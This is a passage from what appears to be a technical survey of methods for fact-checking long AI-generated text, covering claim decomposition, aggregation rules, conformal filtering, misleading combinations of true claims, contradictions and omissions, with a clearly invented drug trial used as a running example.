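Magomere and colleagues criticise dynamic decomposition for splitting too little. It recognised 94% of supported Bing Chat answers but only 8% of unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes true and false claims, and a search based on a large piece is less likely to find evidence against the false part. Their own system, which split each answer into about 31 claims, recognised 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones. Part of the difference may come from the verifiers, because they tested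 dynamic decomposition with its original Llama-3-8B and their own system with MiniCheck.

Training the splitter on the verifier's reward alone also led to coarse splits. It reduced the number of claims per FELM answer from 5.1 to 3.4 and macro-F1 from 68.6% to 64.9%, even though it improved results on biographies like those used in training. With the full set of rewards, the splitter produced 5.2 claims per FELM answer, but its macro-F1 of 67.2% was still below the untrained prompt's 68.6%.

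This comparison doesn't include unsplit text, but Hu and colleagues tested MiniCheck on unsplit answers in a similar setup, and their figures can serve as a rough baseline. With the trained splitter, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 56.4% on FELM, compared with 56.8% unsplit, and 55.5% on Bing Chat, compared with 52.2% unsplit. So even a splitter trained for this verifier improved accuracy by about three points on one dataset and not at all on the other.

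A fitted splitter may also depend on its verifier. Replacing MiniCheck with ClearCheck, another fact-checking model, lowered macro-F1 on the Bing Chat answers from 59.2% to 18.7%. ClearCheck tends to reject claims with high confidence, and these rejections accumulate over about 30 claims per answer.

Roy Dipta and colleagues include a direct comparison with unsplit text. They train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to ask questions about a claim, answer each from the supplied evidence and then give a verdict. One of their seven rewards measures whether each question is needed. A judge model reaches a verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer removed:

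| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | +½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

For example, the judge might be checking the claim that the tarvolin trial had 480 patients and lasted six months. A question about the number of patients scores +1 if removing its answer makes the judge accept the claim. A question about the trial's length scores +½ because the judge rejects the claim with or without its answer. The reward for a set of questions is the lowest score in the set, so useful questions can't make up for a harmful one.

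The trained model reached 86.3% balanced accuracy on the nine benchmarks, compared with 83.7% for the untrained model's direct verdicts. On two benchmarks from outside the training data, it averaged 69.8%, against 68.5% for the better of the two direct prompts. When training left out the reward for needed questions, the average on those two benchmarks fell to 65.0%, below the better direct prompt. The gains are not due to splitting alone, because the trained model had practised on about 5,500 claims and the model given the direct prompts had not. A fairer test would train the same model on the same claims to give its verdict directly.

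## From many verdicts to one

Smaller units of verification produce more verdicts, so the final result depends more on how the aggregation rule treats a few bad verdicts among many good ones.

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, two of them false, and the verifier judges every claim correctly. Averaging the verdicts, as factual precision does, gives the report a score of 99%. A rule that accepts a report only if every claim is true rejects it. Neither result depends on which claims are false. The average is still 99% if one of them is the report's conclusion, even though a reader may then be worse off for having read the report.

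### Averages and minimums

For n claims with scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, the common rules are:

mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

geometric mean = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

minimum = the lowest score

The table applies them to a short answer and a long report. In each, one claim scores 0.05 and all the others score 0.95.

| Rule | 10 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
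| Mean | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the minimum is unaffected by length, but with it one verifier mistake can decide the whole result. This is why Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean. In this example, with their cut-off of 0.5, a single score of 0.05 fails an answer of up to 20 claims but not a longer one. A cut-off that works for short answers may therefore be far too lenient for a forty-page report.

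The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses the geometric mean, but flags the whole response if the evidence contradicts any claim more strongly than it supports it. Such a claim affects the mean less in a longer response, but still triggers the flag.

### Strict rules and false alarms

With yes-or-no verdicts, the counterpart of the minimum is *all-must-pass*, which accepts a report only if every claim passes. If the verifier wrongly flags a correct claim with probability f, and its errors are independent, then

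chance of accepting a flawless report = (1 − f)ⁿ

One rule accepts a report only if every claim passes. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, independently of one another, a report with 200 correct claims passes with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To accept 90% of such reports, the verifier could wrongly flag only about one correct claim in 1,900. This rule makes more sense for a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion.

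A softer rule allows up to a fixed number of flags. The table uses the same 1% false alarm rate and an assumed 90% chance that the verifier catches each false claim.

| Flags tolerated | Flawless reports accepted | Reports with two false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 68% | 19% |
| 3 | 86% | 46% |
| 4 | 95% | 72% |

No setting works well, because a 200-claim report gets about two false alarms on average, as many as the flawed report has real errors. Rechecking the flagged claims would be better than counting them. The flawed report has about four flagged claims on average, which a person could check one by one.

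### When the verifier's errors are correlated

These figures assume independent errors, but related claims often depend on the same search results, and one misleading page can cause the verifier to reject all of those claims. Suppose false alarms affect groups of ten claims at a time. The 200-claim report then has 20 groups, and the all-must-pass rule accepts a flawless report with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, instead of 13%. If false alarms affected all 200 claims at once, the rule would accept 99% of flawless reports.

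The average number of false alarms is still two per report, but they now come in groups of ten, so tolerating up to nine flags doesn't affect whether a flawless report passes. The mean also becomes less reliable, because the standard deviation of the number of false alarms rises from 1.4 claims to about 4.5.

Missed detections are more dangerous when a verifier's errors are correlated. Suppose an output contains two false claims and the verifier misses each one 10% of the time. It misses both 1% of the time if its errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they have the same cause. Adding a second verifier that tends to miss the same errors gives little extra protection. Safety assessments that combine several pieces of evidence have the same problem.

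### Checking a random sample

Checking every claim may cost too much, so a reviewer might check 20 of the 200 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two false claims is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199) ≈ 19%

If two of a report's 200 claims are false, a checker has to sample 59 claims at random for an even chance of finding at least one of them, and 155 for a 95% chance. Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 20 of the 200 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Sampling can therefore show that a report is generally unreliable, but it is a poor way to show that a report has no serious error.

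The 19% figure also applies only to a perfect verifier. With the error rates used above, a reviewer who rejects a report whenever the verifier flags a sampled claim will reject 32% of reports with two false claims and 18% of reports with none. Correlated misses hardly change the 32%, because the sample contains both false claims only about 1% of the time. Correlated false alarms would lower the 18% somewhat if some of the sampled claims relied on the same evidence.

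How the reviewer draws the sample also matters. Checking whole paragraphs is convenient, but if the report has 20 paragraphs of ten claims each and both false claims are in the same paragraph, the chance of finding them by checking two paragraphs falls to 10%.

### Weighting by importance

Neither sampling nor averaging treats the conclusion differently from a minor detail. A weighted mean can:

weighted mean = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)

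If the conclusion of the 200-claim report is false and counts 50 times as much as any other claim, the score falls from 99% to 80%.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows why this might be needed. When an answer's key facts are false, its FActScore precision starts low, then rises as the answer goes on and correct minor claims outnumber the false ones. One of the paper's remedies gives each claim a lower weight than the claim ranked above it, but the main metrics leave this version out because claims of neighbouring rank are often equally important.

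To rank facts by importance, *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question, merges equivalent claims, and gives more weight to facts that more of the models mention. This is easy to automate, but it measures how commonly models mention a fact, not how much a reader needs it. A rare side effect could get a low weight because most of the models left it out. Jafari and colleagues instead weight the facts an answer should contain by relevance and salience, so importance affects recall as well as precision.

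### Changing only the rule

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the aggregation rule matters when everything else stays fixed. Each unit is a checklist item, a yes-or-no question that a judge model answers about an output. By default, the output passes only if every answer is yes.

The main task uses 12 invented cloud-computing systems with planted security problems. The judge, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, compares each security report with a full inventory of the system it describes. Of the 108 reports, 36 are correct and 72 contain a flaw, such as a missed problem, an invented one, or one attributed to the wrong part of the system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist for each system, with about eight checks on average.

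Under the all-must-pass rule, these checklists passed only two of the 36 correct reports (5.6%). When the researchers kept the judge's answers but allowed one "no", the checklists passed 25 (69.4%). The model had already reworded its own checks over three rounds, but the pass rate had stayed at 5.6%.

The looser rule passes any flawed report that only one check catches. It also leaves the bad checks in place. Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports tested for something the task didn't require, such as "does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?". After Opus revised the checklists using 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", they passed more than 80% of the correct reports under all-must-pass and caught every flawed one. On the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels, they passed 75% of the correct reports. With the revised checklists, 24 of the 72 flawed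 reports failed only one check, so allowing one "no" would have passed those 24.

Asgari and colleagues find the checks at fault by dividing the blame for each rejected correct report equally among the checks that failed it. If three checks failed the report, each gets a third of the blame. They divide credit for rejecting flawed reports in the same way. A check with much blame and little credit is a candidate for deletion, but a check can also have no credit because the test set lacks the flaw it guards against.

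If checks make errors independently, ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs should together pass 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of them. Across 12 versions of the checklists, multiplying each system's pass rates on the individual checks predicted its overall pass rate within two points. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because each system has only three correct reports. If one check fails all three, the predicted and actual rates are both zero, whether or not the errors are correlated.

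The researchers repeated part of the experiment on 160 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations. The same model judged these texts with general checklists of different lengths.

| What the judge used | Faithful responses passed | Hallucinated responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist, one verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
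| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Increasing the number of checks from three to ten caught at most four percentage points more of the hallucinated responses but rejected another 36% of the faithful ones. One of the ten checks, which forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, alone rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions that required combining several passages. When the judge instead read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, a borderline inference no longer decided the outcome by itself, and the judge passed 75% of the faithful responses.

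A poorly chosen test set can hide this problem. The generated security checklists caught 98.6% of flawed reports but also failed almost every correct one. They would be 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of reports are flawed, but 52% accurate on a balanced set, which is about the same as guessing. The experiments used small samples and only Claude models as judges and checklist writers, but the effect of the rule is far larger than the few-point differences between judges.

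### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

A system can also delete doubtful claims and keep the rest of the answer. *Conformal filtering* does this with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method for language models. It works as follows:

1. Collect n answers, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false. This is the calibration set.
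2. Give every claim a confidence score that doesn't use the labels. One method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each answer i, find Vᵢ, the highest score of any false claim. Deleting every claim that scores Vᵢ or lower would leave only true ones.
4. Sort these values and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the error rate that the user will accept.
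5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its V is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 30 calibration answers, a 90% target uses the 28th smallest value. A 95% target uses the 30th, which is the largest, so the most confident falsehood in the calibration set determines how much the system deletes from every future answer.

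The guarantee covers the whole filtered answer. A 90% target means that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims, which is stricter than having 90% of claims true. But the guarantee holds on average over new answers and possible calibration sets, and doesn't give the probability that any particular answer is free of false claims. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of filtered answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits of the data. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that an average can also hide weaker protection for some groups, and gives a version that calibrates for each group.

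Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies without a false claim from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Higher targets can require removing many more claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the method on models that decide when to search for more evidence. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna at the 95% target.

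| Dataset | Answers fully supported before filtering | Answers with any claims left | Claims left | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, the filter emptied more than four fifths of the answers. About 98% of the filtered answers therefore met the standard, but the rate was only 89% among non-empty answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), by the same researchers, reports a wider gap. With GPT-4o-mini, 96% of Natural Questions answers met the standard, but fewer than 10% had any claims left, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

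Part of this problem comes from the scores. Rehman and Yeh used a small embedding model to compare claims with retrieved passages, and a score that separates true from false claims more cleanly would allow a lower threshold. The model that wrote the answers also labeled the claims, so the results depend on how accurately it labels its own claims.

The guarantee can fail when new answers differ from the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of filtered answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee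 but left many more answers empty.

### Claims that depend on deleted claims

Deleting a claim can remove the support for other claims that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. An ordinary filter deletes the second calculation but keeps the next step, "Setting these equal", which no longer makes sense. Even if every remaining claim is true, a reader can't follow or check the argument.

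In one method for filtering claims, GPT-4o first draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. The filter can keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on, and the calibration uses these connected sets of claims. On competition mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers were both correct and properly supported, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims.

The remaining text was also more useful as a starting point. When GPT completed answers filtered at a 95% target, 10% of its new answers contained errors, compared with 26% when an ordinary filter had deleted the claims and 28% when GPT answered from scratch.

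The method needs a usable graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues couldn't get one for biographies, whose facts mostly don't depend on one another, and GPT-4o performed poorly on long arguments with many claims. Research reports pose both difficulties, since they mix independent facts with conclusions that may depend on findings many pages earlier. For example, a filter might delete the finding that tarvolin lowered blood pressure but keep a recommendation based on that finding. Rewriting the recommendation to name the drug would make it clear but wouldn't restore the reason for it.

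## True claims that mislead together

The rules in the last section all combine verdicts on separate claims, so a report passes every rule if all its claims are true. That result is right only if true claims always make a true text together. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that FActScore and similar measures rely on this assumption, and that it can fail.

The assumption holds in strict logic, since joining true statements with "and" gives a true statement. But readers also learn from a text how its claims are related, such as that two sentences concern the same person, that one event came before another, or that one fact explains another. Splitting the text into claims can drop these relations, as it did with the reason for the French visa cancellations, and then they are not checked.

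*Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, distinguishes soundness, which depends on what statements mean, from misleadingness, which depends on what a reader infers. Splitting a claim can preserve its soundness but lose what made it misleading. None of the work in the survey offers a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves even its truth. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that use formal logic. These systems accept a claim if it follows validly from trusted premises, but fact-checkers also look for claims that are technically true and still misleading.

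The table shows four kinds of combination error, using new facts about the invented tarvolin trial. A verifier could find support for every claim in the middle column.

| Error | Claims | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two people merged | Maria Keller led the trial. Maria Keller founded a clinic in Graz. | They are different women. |
| False order | Blood pressure fell. The investigators halved the dose. | The dose change came first. |
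| Contradiction | The trial had 420 patients (page 2). The trial had 395 patients (page 30). | 420 joined and 395 finished, but the report doesn't explain this. |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | Blood pressure fell. Patients slept better. | The report links them with "so", but patients slept better because tarvolin makes people drowsy. |

### Two people in one biography

Wikipedia has pages for two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. When Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each claim matches one of the two pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

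To see how often this happens, they collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. The models received five passages from a Wikipedia search and wrote a biography from them. Chiang and Lee then scored the results with D-FActScore, which changes how the claims are checked:

1. Split the biography into atomic claims, as FActScore does.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
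3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

The score is still the share of supported claims. All the claims about Dick Hanley fall into one group, so one of the two dates must count as unsupported. A biography that clearly describes two men produces two groups and is not penalized.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography.

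| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The two open models' scores fell by about 9 and 16 points, and their ranking reversed. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which produces true claims but doesn't make clear who they are about. ChatGPT's answers usually said that there were several people.

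These models are old, and Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the figures don't show how often current models merge people. The scoring method also depends on correct grouping, and an automatic version found a drop of only 9 points for Llama, where people had found 16. The method can still give a high score to a biography that merges two people. If nine claims fit one Maria Keller and the tenth fits the other, the score is 90%, even though the biography as a whole describes neither of them. The method also needs a source that already separates people. Wikipedia does, but on the open web a system would first have to work out which profiles and publications belong to the same person.

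### True events in a false order

Suppose Mike was violent towards Amy, they broke up, and Amy later went out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence and some of the blame shifts to Amy, even though every event happened. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) use an example like this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* to introduce MontageLie, a benchmark of misleading summaries made from true events.

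They started with summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the previous ones. When given the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the false order.

The difficulty of each summary depends on its *inversions*, the pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. For n events,

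shuffle degree = inversions ÷ [n × (n − 1) ÷ 2]

Five events form ten pairs. The order 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 inverts nine of them, so its shuffle degree is 0.9 and it is easy to detect. The order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 inverts one, so its degree is 0.1 and it is in the group that is hardest to detect.

MontageLie has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source text averaging about 4,200 words, one correct summary, a false summary at each of four levels, and rephrased versions of all these summaries. The table shows AUC, which here is the chance that a method scores a correct summary above a reordered one. The ranges in the table are shuffle degrees.

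| Method | Easy (0.80–0.90) | Medium (0.55–0.65) | Hard (0.30–0.40) | Extreme (0.05–0.15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| AlignScore, by sentence | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.568 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| DoveScore | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.579 | 0.653 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its design. But reading the whole text also worked poorly. GPT-4o-mini had the best average of the ten models that Zheng and colleagues tested this way, and it still preferred the reordered summary more than a third of the time.

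DoveScore, the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, gives event order its own check. A model splits the summary into events, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptions that have no place in time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each one against the source. Then it sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the summary. The score is

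DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of claims that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders.

With the same model, DoveScore's average AUC is 0.148 higher than FActScore's but only 0.010 higher than the holistic check's, and at the extreme level it is slightly lower than the holistic check's. This may be because DoveScore averages over pairs of events, which can hide a serious error just as averaging over claims can. For example, a summary with six events and four descriptions, all true, has 15 pairs of events. Reversing one pair gives O = 14/15 and a score of 0.96. If that reversal swaps cause and effect, the summary may be thoroughly misleading but lose only 0.04. Reporting O separately, or showing the reader each reversed pair, would make better use of the same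 check.

### What newer models miss

The MontageLie results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *When Verification Fails*, but with single claims and short evidence. In the test's false claims, the most prominent fact is correct, but the relationship between the facts is wrong. For example, a claim might correctly state that a drug lowered blood pressure in men and in women, then wrongly add that it worked equally well in both.

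To make such claims, GPT-5-mini drew a graph with five facts from the evidence at the bottom, three relations between them in the middle and three broader conclusions at the top. It corrupted one relation or conclusion and left the facts unchanged. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. The table compares these false combinations with ordinary false claims, in which a number, trend or name is wrong.

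| Model | Evidence | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Clinical trials | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clinical trials | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Clinical trials | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
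| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

GPT-5.4 lost about five points on false combinations, far fewer than Gemini. Some of its advantage comes from being stricter, since it also rejected many more true claims, especially about charts.

The most useful result for choosing a unit came from giving the verifier models extra information. A list of the separate facts didn't consistently improve their scores. Adding the relations between the facts did help, and adding the conclusions as well made the scores nearly perfect on clinical trials and tables, though that left the models little to work out. The models could find the facts but often failed to combine them, so splitting the evidence more finely wouldn't have solved the problem.

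Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. Gemini rejected more false combinations when prompted to list every part of a claim and accept only what the evidence supported, but it also rejected more true claims. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on such examples had a similar effect.

Small models can fail to combine two dates even when they know both. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that a model reliably knew each date, then asked questions that combined two of them. DeepHermes-3, with about 8 billion parameters, got nine of 19 questions wrong, while Qwen3-8B got none of its 17 wrong. Letting models reason before answering cut failures by a factor of three to five, so a cheap model that sorts events should probably be allowed to reason first.

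### Contradictions between distant passages

*TVIR* (2026), which evaluates AI research reports, defines a contradiction as two or more statements that, at face value, "cannot all be true at the same time", with no explanation in the report. By this definition, the two patient counts in the tarvolin report contradict each other until the report mentions that some patients dropped out.

In many contradictions, one of the statements is false, and a claim-by-claim check may catch it if the verifier has a good source. Comparing passages with each other needs no source, which matters for new research results and fiction.

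Some of the best measurements of contradictions in long outputs come from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their checker, based on o4-mini, extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction. It found roughly one contradiction per 88,000 words by GPT-5, one per 33,000 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one per 19,000 by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

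Contradictory statements about dates and places were on average about 30% of the story's length apart, or some 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. A verifier shown only a few sentences on either side of a claim would miss most of these contradictions.

The real rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many contradictions. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55.0%, and 88% of its flags were correct. Two professional novelists found 17.1%. They earned a dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days, so the comparison favors the checker, but it also shows that people reading a long text in a hurry can miss most of the errors.

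### Conclusions that don't follow

Chiang and Lee give the example of the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both halves are true, and D-FActScore would accept them. A claim check may still catch a false conclusion. The harder cases are a true conclusion with a bad reason and a new conclusion that no source has yet confirmed or refuted.

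Such gaps are less obvious in a professional-sounding report. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report on the market for cell lysis devices, which break open cells in laboratories. The report attributes rising demand to growth in the biomedical industry, but doesn't identify which kinds of laboratory work are growing or why they need more of these devices. A verifier could confirm that the industry and the market both grew without learning whether one caused the other. If the report spelled out the link, the verifier could check, for instance, whether laboratories process more samples and whether their existing devices can keep up.

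Conclusions in a report seldom follow with certainty the way steps in a proof do, so verifiers must judge how strong the link between evidence and conclusion needs to be. They may also fill in a missing link themselves. Zhao and colleagues damaged reports in specific ways and asked models to choose between the damaged and original versions. OpenAI's o3 was unusually likely to prefer reports with missing reasons or broken transitions. Zhao and colleagues explain that models trained to reason fill such gaps as they read, which would make a capable judge more forgiving of a bad argument.

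Checking the reasoning directly helps. *DREAM* (2026) describes an experiment with ten pairs of reports, in which one report in each pair was fluent but contained planted flaws such as circular arguments. The flawed reports scored about 9% lower on average on an existing measure of overall report quality, though they often scored higher. They scored about 40% lower on a check aimed at the reasoning. The sample is small, and the same researchers designed the check and planted the flaws.

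### Choosing which relations to check

Each of these repairs treats a relation between claims as a unit with its own verdict. But a report with 200 claims has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs. If a verifier tested them all and wrongly flagged 1%, a flawless report would get 199 false alarms. A method therefore has to choose which pairs to test. D-FActScore compares only claims that seem to share a subject, and DoveScore compares only events.

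For contradictions, a system can look for claims on the same topic. *CLASH*, by As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), searches workplace policies for rules that conflict. One of its test collections has 1,755 clauses and so more than 1.5 million pairs. The system narrows them down in stages:

1. A model adds a sentence of context to each clause, for instance that a rule about supervisors' approval concerns vacation leave.
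2. The model invents a clause that would contradict each real one. A search then picks the 25 real clauses that are closest to the original and the invented contradiction combined. About 31,000 pairs remain, or 2%.
3. GPT-5 mini screens these pairs and keeps 490.
4. GPT-5.1 judges each remaining pair, with the five clauses before and after each clause in view.

The researchers had planted 100 contradictions. The screening kept 92 of them, and GPT-5.1 confirmed 76, with five false alarms. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because an exception in the next clause resolved the conflict. The false alarm counts are somewhat low because they leave out flagged pairs that contain a planted clause. In a separate comparison, two other models searched whole documents for contradictions. They found over 90%, but fewer than 14% of their reports were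 correct.

*CLASH* also found five real contradictions, including two university policies that require different forms for the same discrimination report. But its method would rule out a smaller share of pairs in a research report. With 25 neighbours for each of 200 claims, up to 5,000 pairs would remain, a quarter of the total. Searching by topic is also a poor way to find a false causal link, because the link may join two very different subjects.

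An experiment with Claude Opus 5 suggests that selecting and verifying relations both matter. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in documents that set out how AI models should behave. A direct prompt produced 16 reports of inconsistencies, none of them valid. Using a graph to select related rules, without separate verification, produced 221 reports, three of them valid. Using both the graph and verification produced 13 reports, five of them valid, at about $11 per valid report. Grouping rules by document section instead of by graph produced only one valid report.

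Even a perfect check of every pair of claims would miss some contradictions. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Suppose a trial has two groups, and a report places Anna and Ben in different groups, Ben and Carla in different groups, and Carla and Anna in different groups. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

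Zhao and colleagues found a case like this in an AI-written report on income groups in China. The report put 1%, 10% and 45% of households in three groups, and about 25% in the poorest groups combined. It put 80 million households in another group, which is also 25% if its other household counts are right. These shares add up to about 106%, without counting the richest group. No three of them add up to more than 100%, so a verifier would have to consider at least four together to see the contradiction.

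A model might never compare those four figures, but ordinary software can add up every set of shares that should total 100%. Formal checks work well when the relation is arithmetic. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* reports that VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver to test financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. The methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

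## Errors of omission

Someone could correct every false claim in the tarvolin summary, and every misleading link between its claims, without noticing that it omits three deaths. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why checking the same claims more carefully wouldn't help. If two trials were identical except that three patients died in one of them, and the same summary described both, even a perfect verifier would give the same verdicts on its claims in both cases. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the summary leaves out any deaths.

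In symbols, let A be the set of statements in the output, and let R₁ and R₂ be two possible sets of statements that it should contain. If

R₁ ∩ A = R₂ ∩ A

then checking the members of A can't tell R₁ from R₂, however much they differ outside A. To find the omission, the verifier has to ask about deaths, which means thinking of them first.

Sometimes an output contains evidence of its own omission. If a report says that 420 patients joined a trial and 395 finished it, a reader can see that 25 are unaccounted for. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a known total can't show what is missing, only that something is. When an output contains no such evidence, the units have to come from outside it.

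| Origin of the units | Example for the tarvolin summary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Every event in the trial record | Most of the record doesn't belong in a summary |
| The question | "Is tarvolin safe?" calls for the number of deaths | A vague question requires little |
| A list of requirements | "Reports all deaths during the trial" | Someone has to write the list |

### Brevity and material omissions

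A summary has to leave out most of its source. Omitting the colour of the tarvolin tablets is harmless, but omitting the deaths could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. For news articles, *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts benign summarization with manipulation, such as leaving out the background to a protest so that the conflict with the police looks worse.

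A verifier therefore needs a standard for which omissions are *material*, meaning they matter to someone relying on the text. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, calls required information critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate answer would create a credible safety risk, defeat the task, make a key decision impossible or seriously distort the conclusion. The three deaths meet this test, unlike the tablets' colour.

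Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, use a more specific standard for the notes that doctors keep of consultations. A grader asks these questions in order:

1. Would a competent doctor who reads the note plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk? If so, it is also critical.
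3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the missing fact is "supporting".
4. Otherwise the fact is "peripheral".

A missing drug allergy is graded critical, a missing occupation usually supporting, and missing small talk peripheral. Two AI models hardly agreed on these grades without written rules, with an agreement score of 0.18, while two models given the rules reached 0.66. The models and many of the facts also differed between the two tests, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement.

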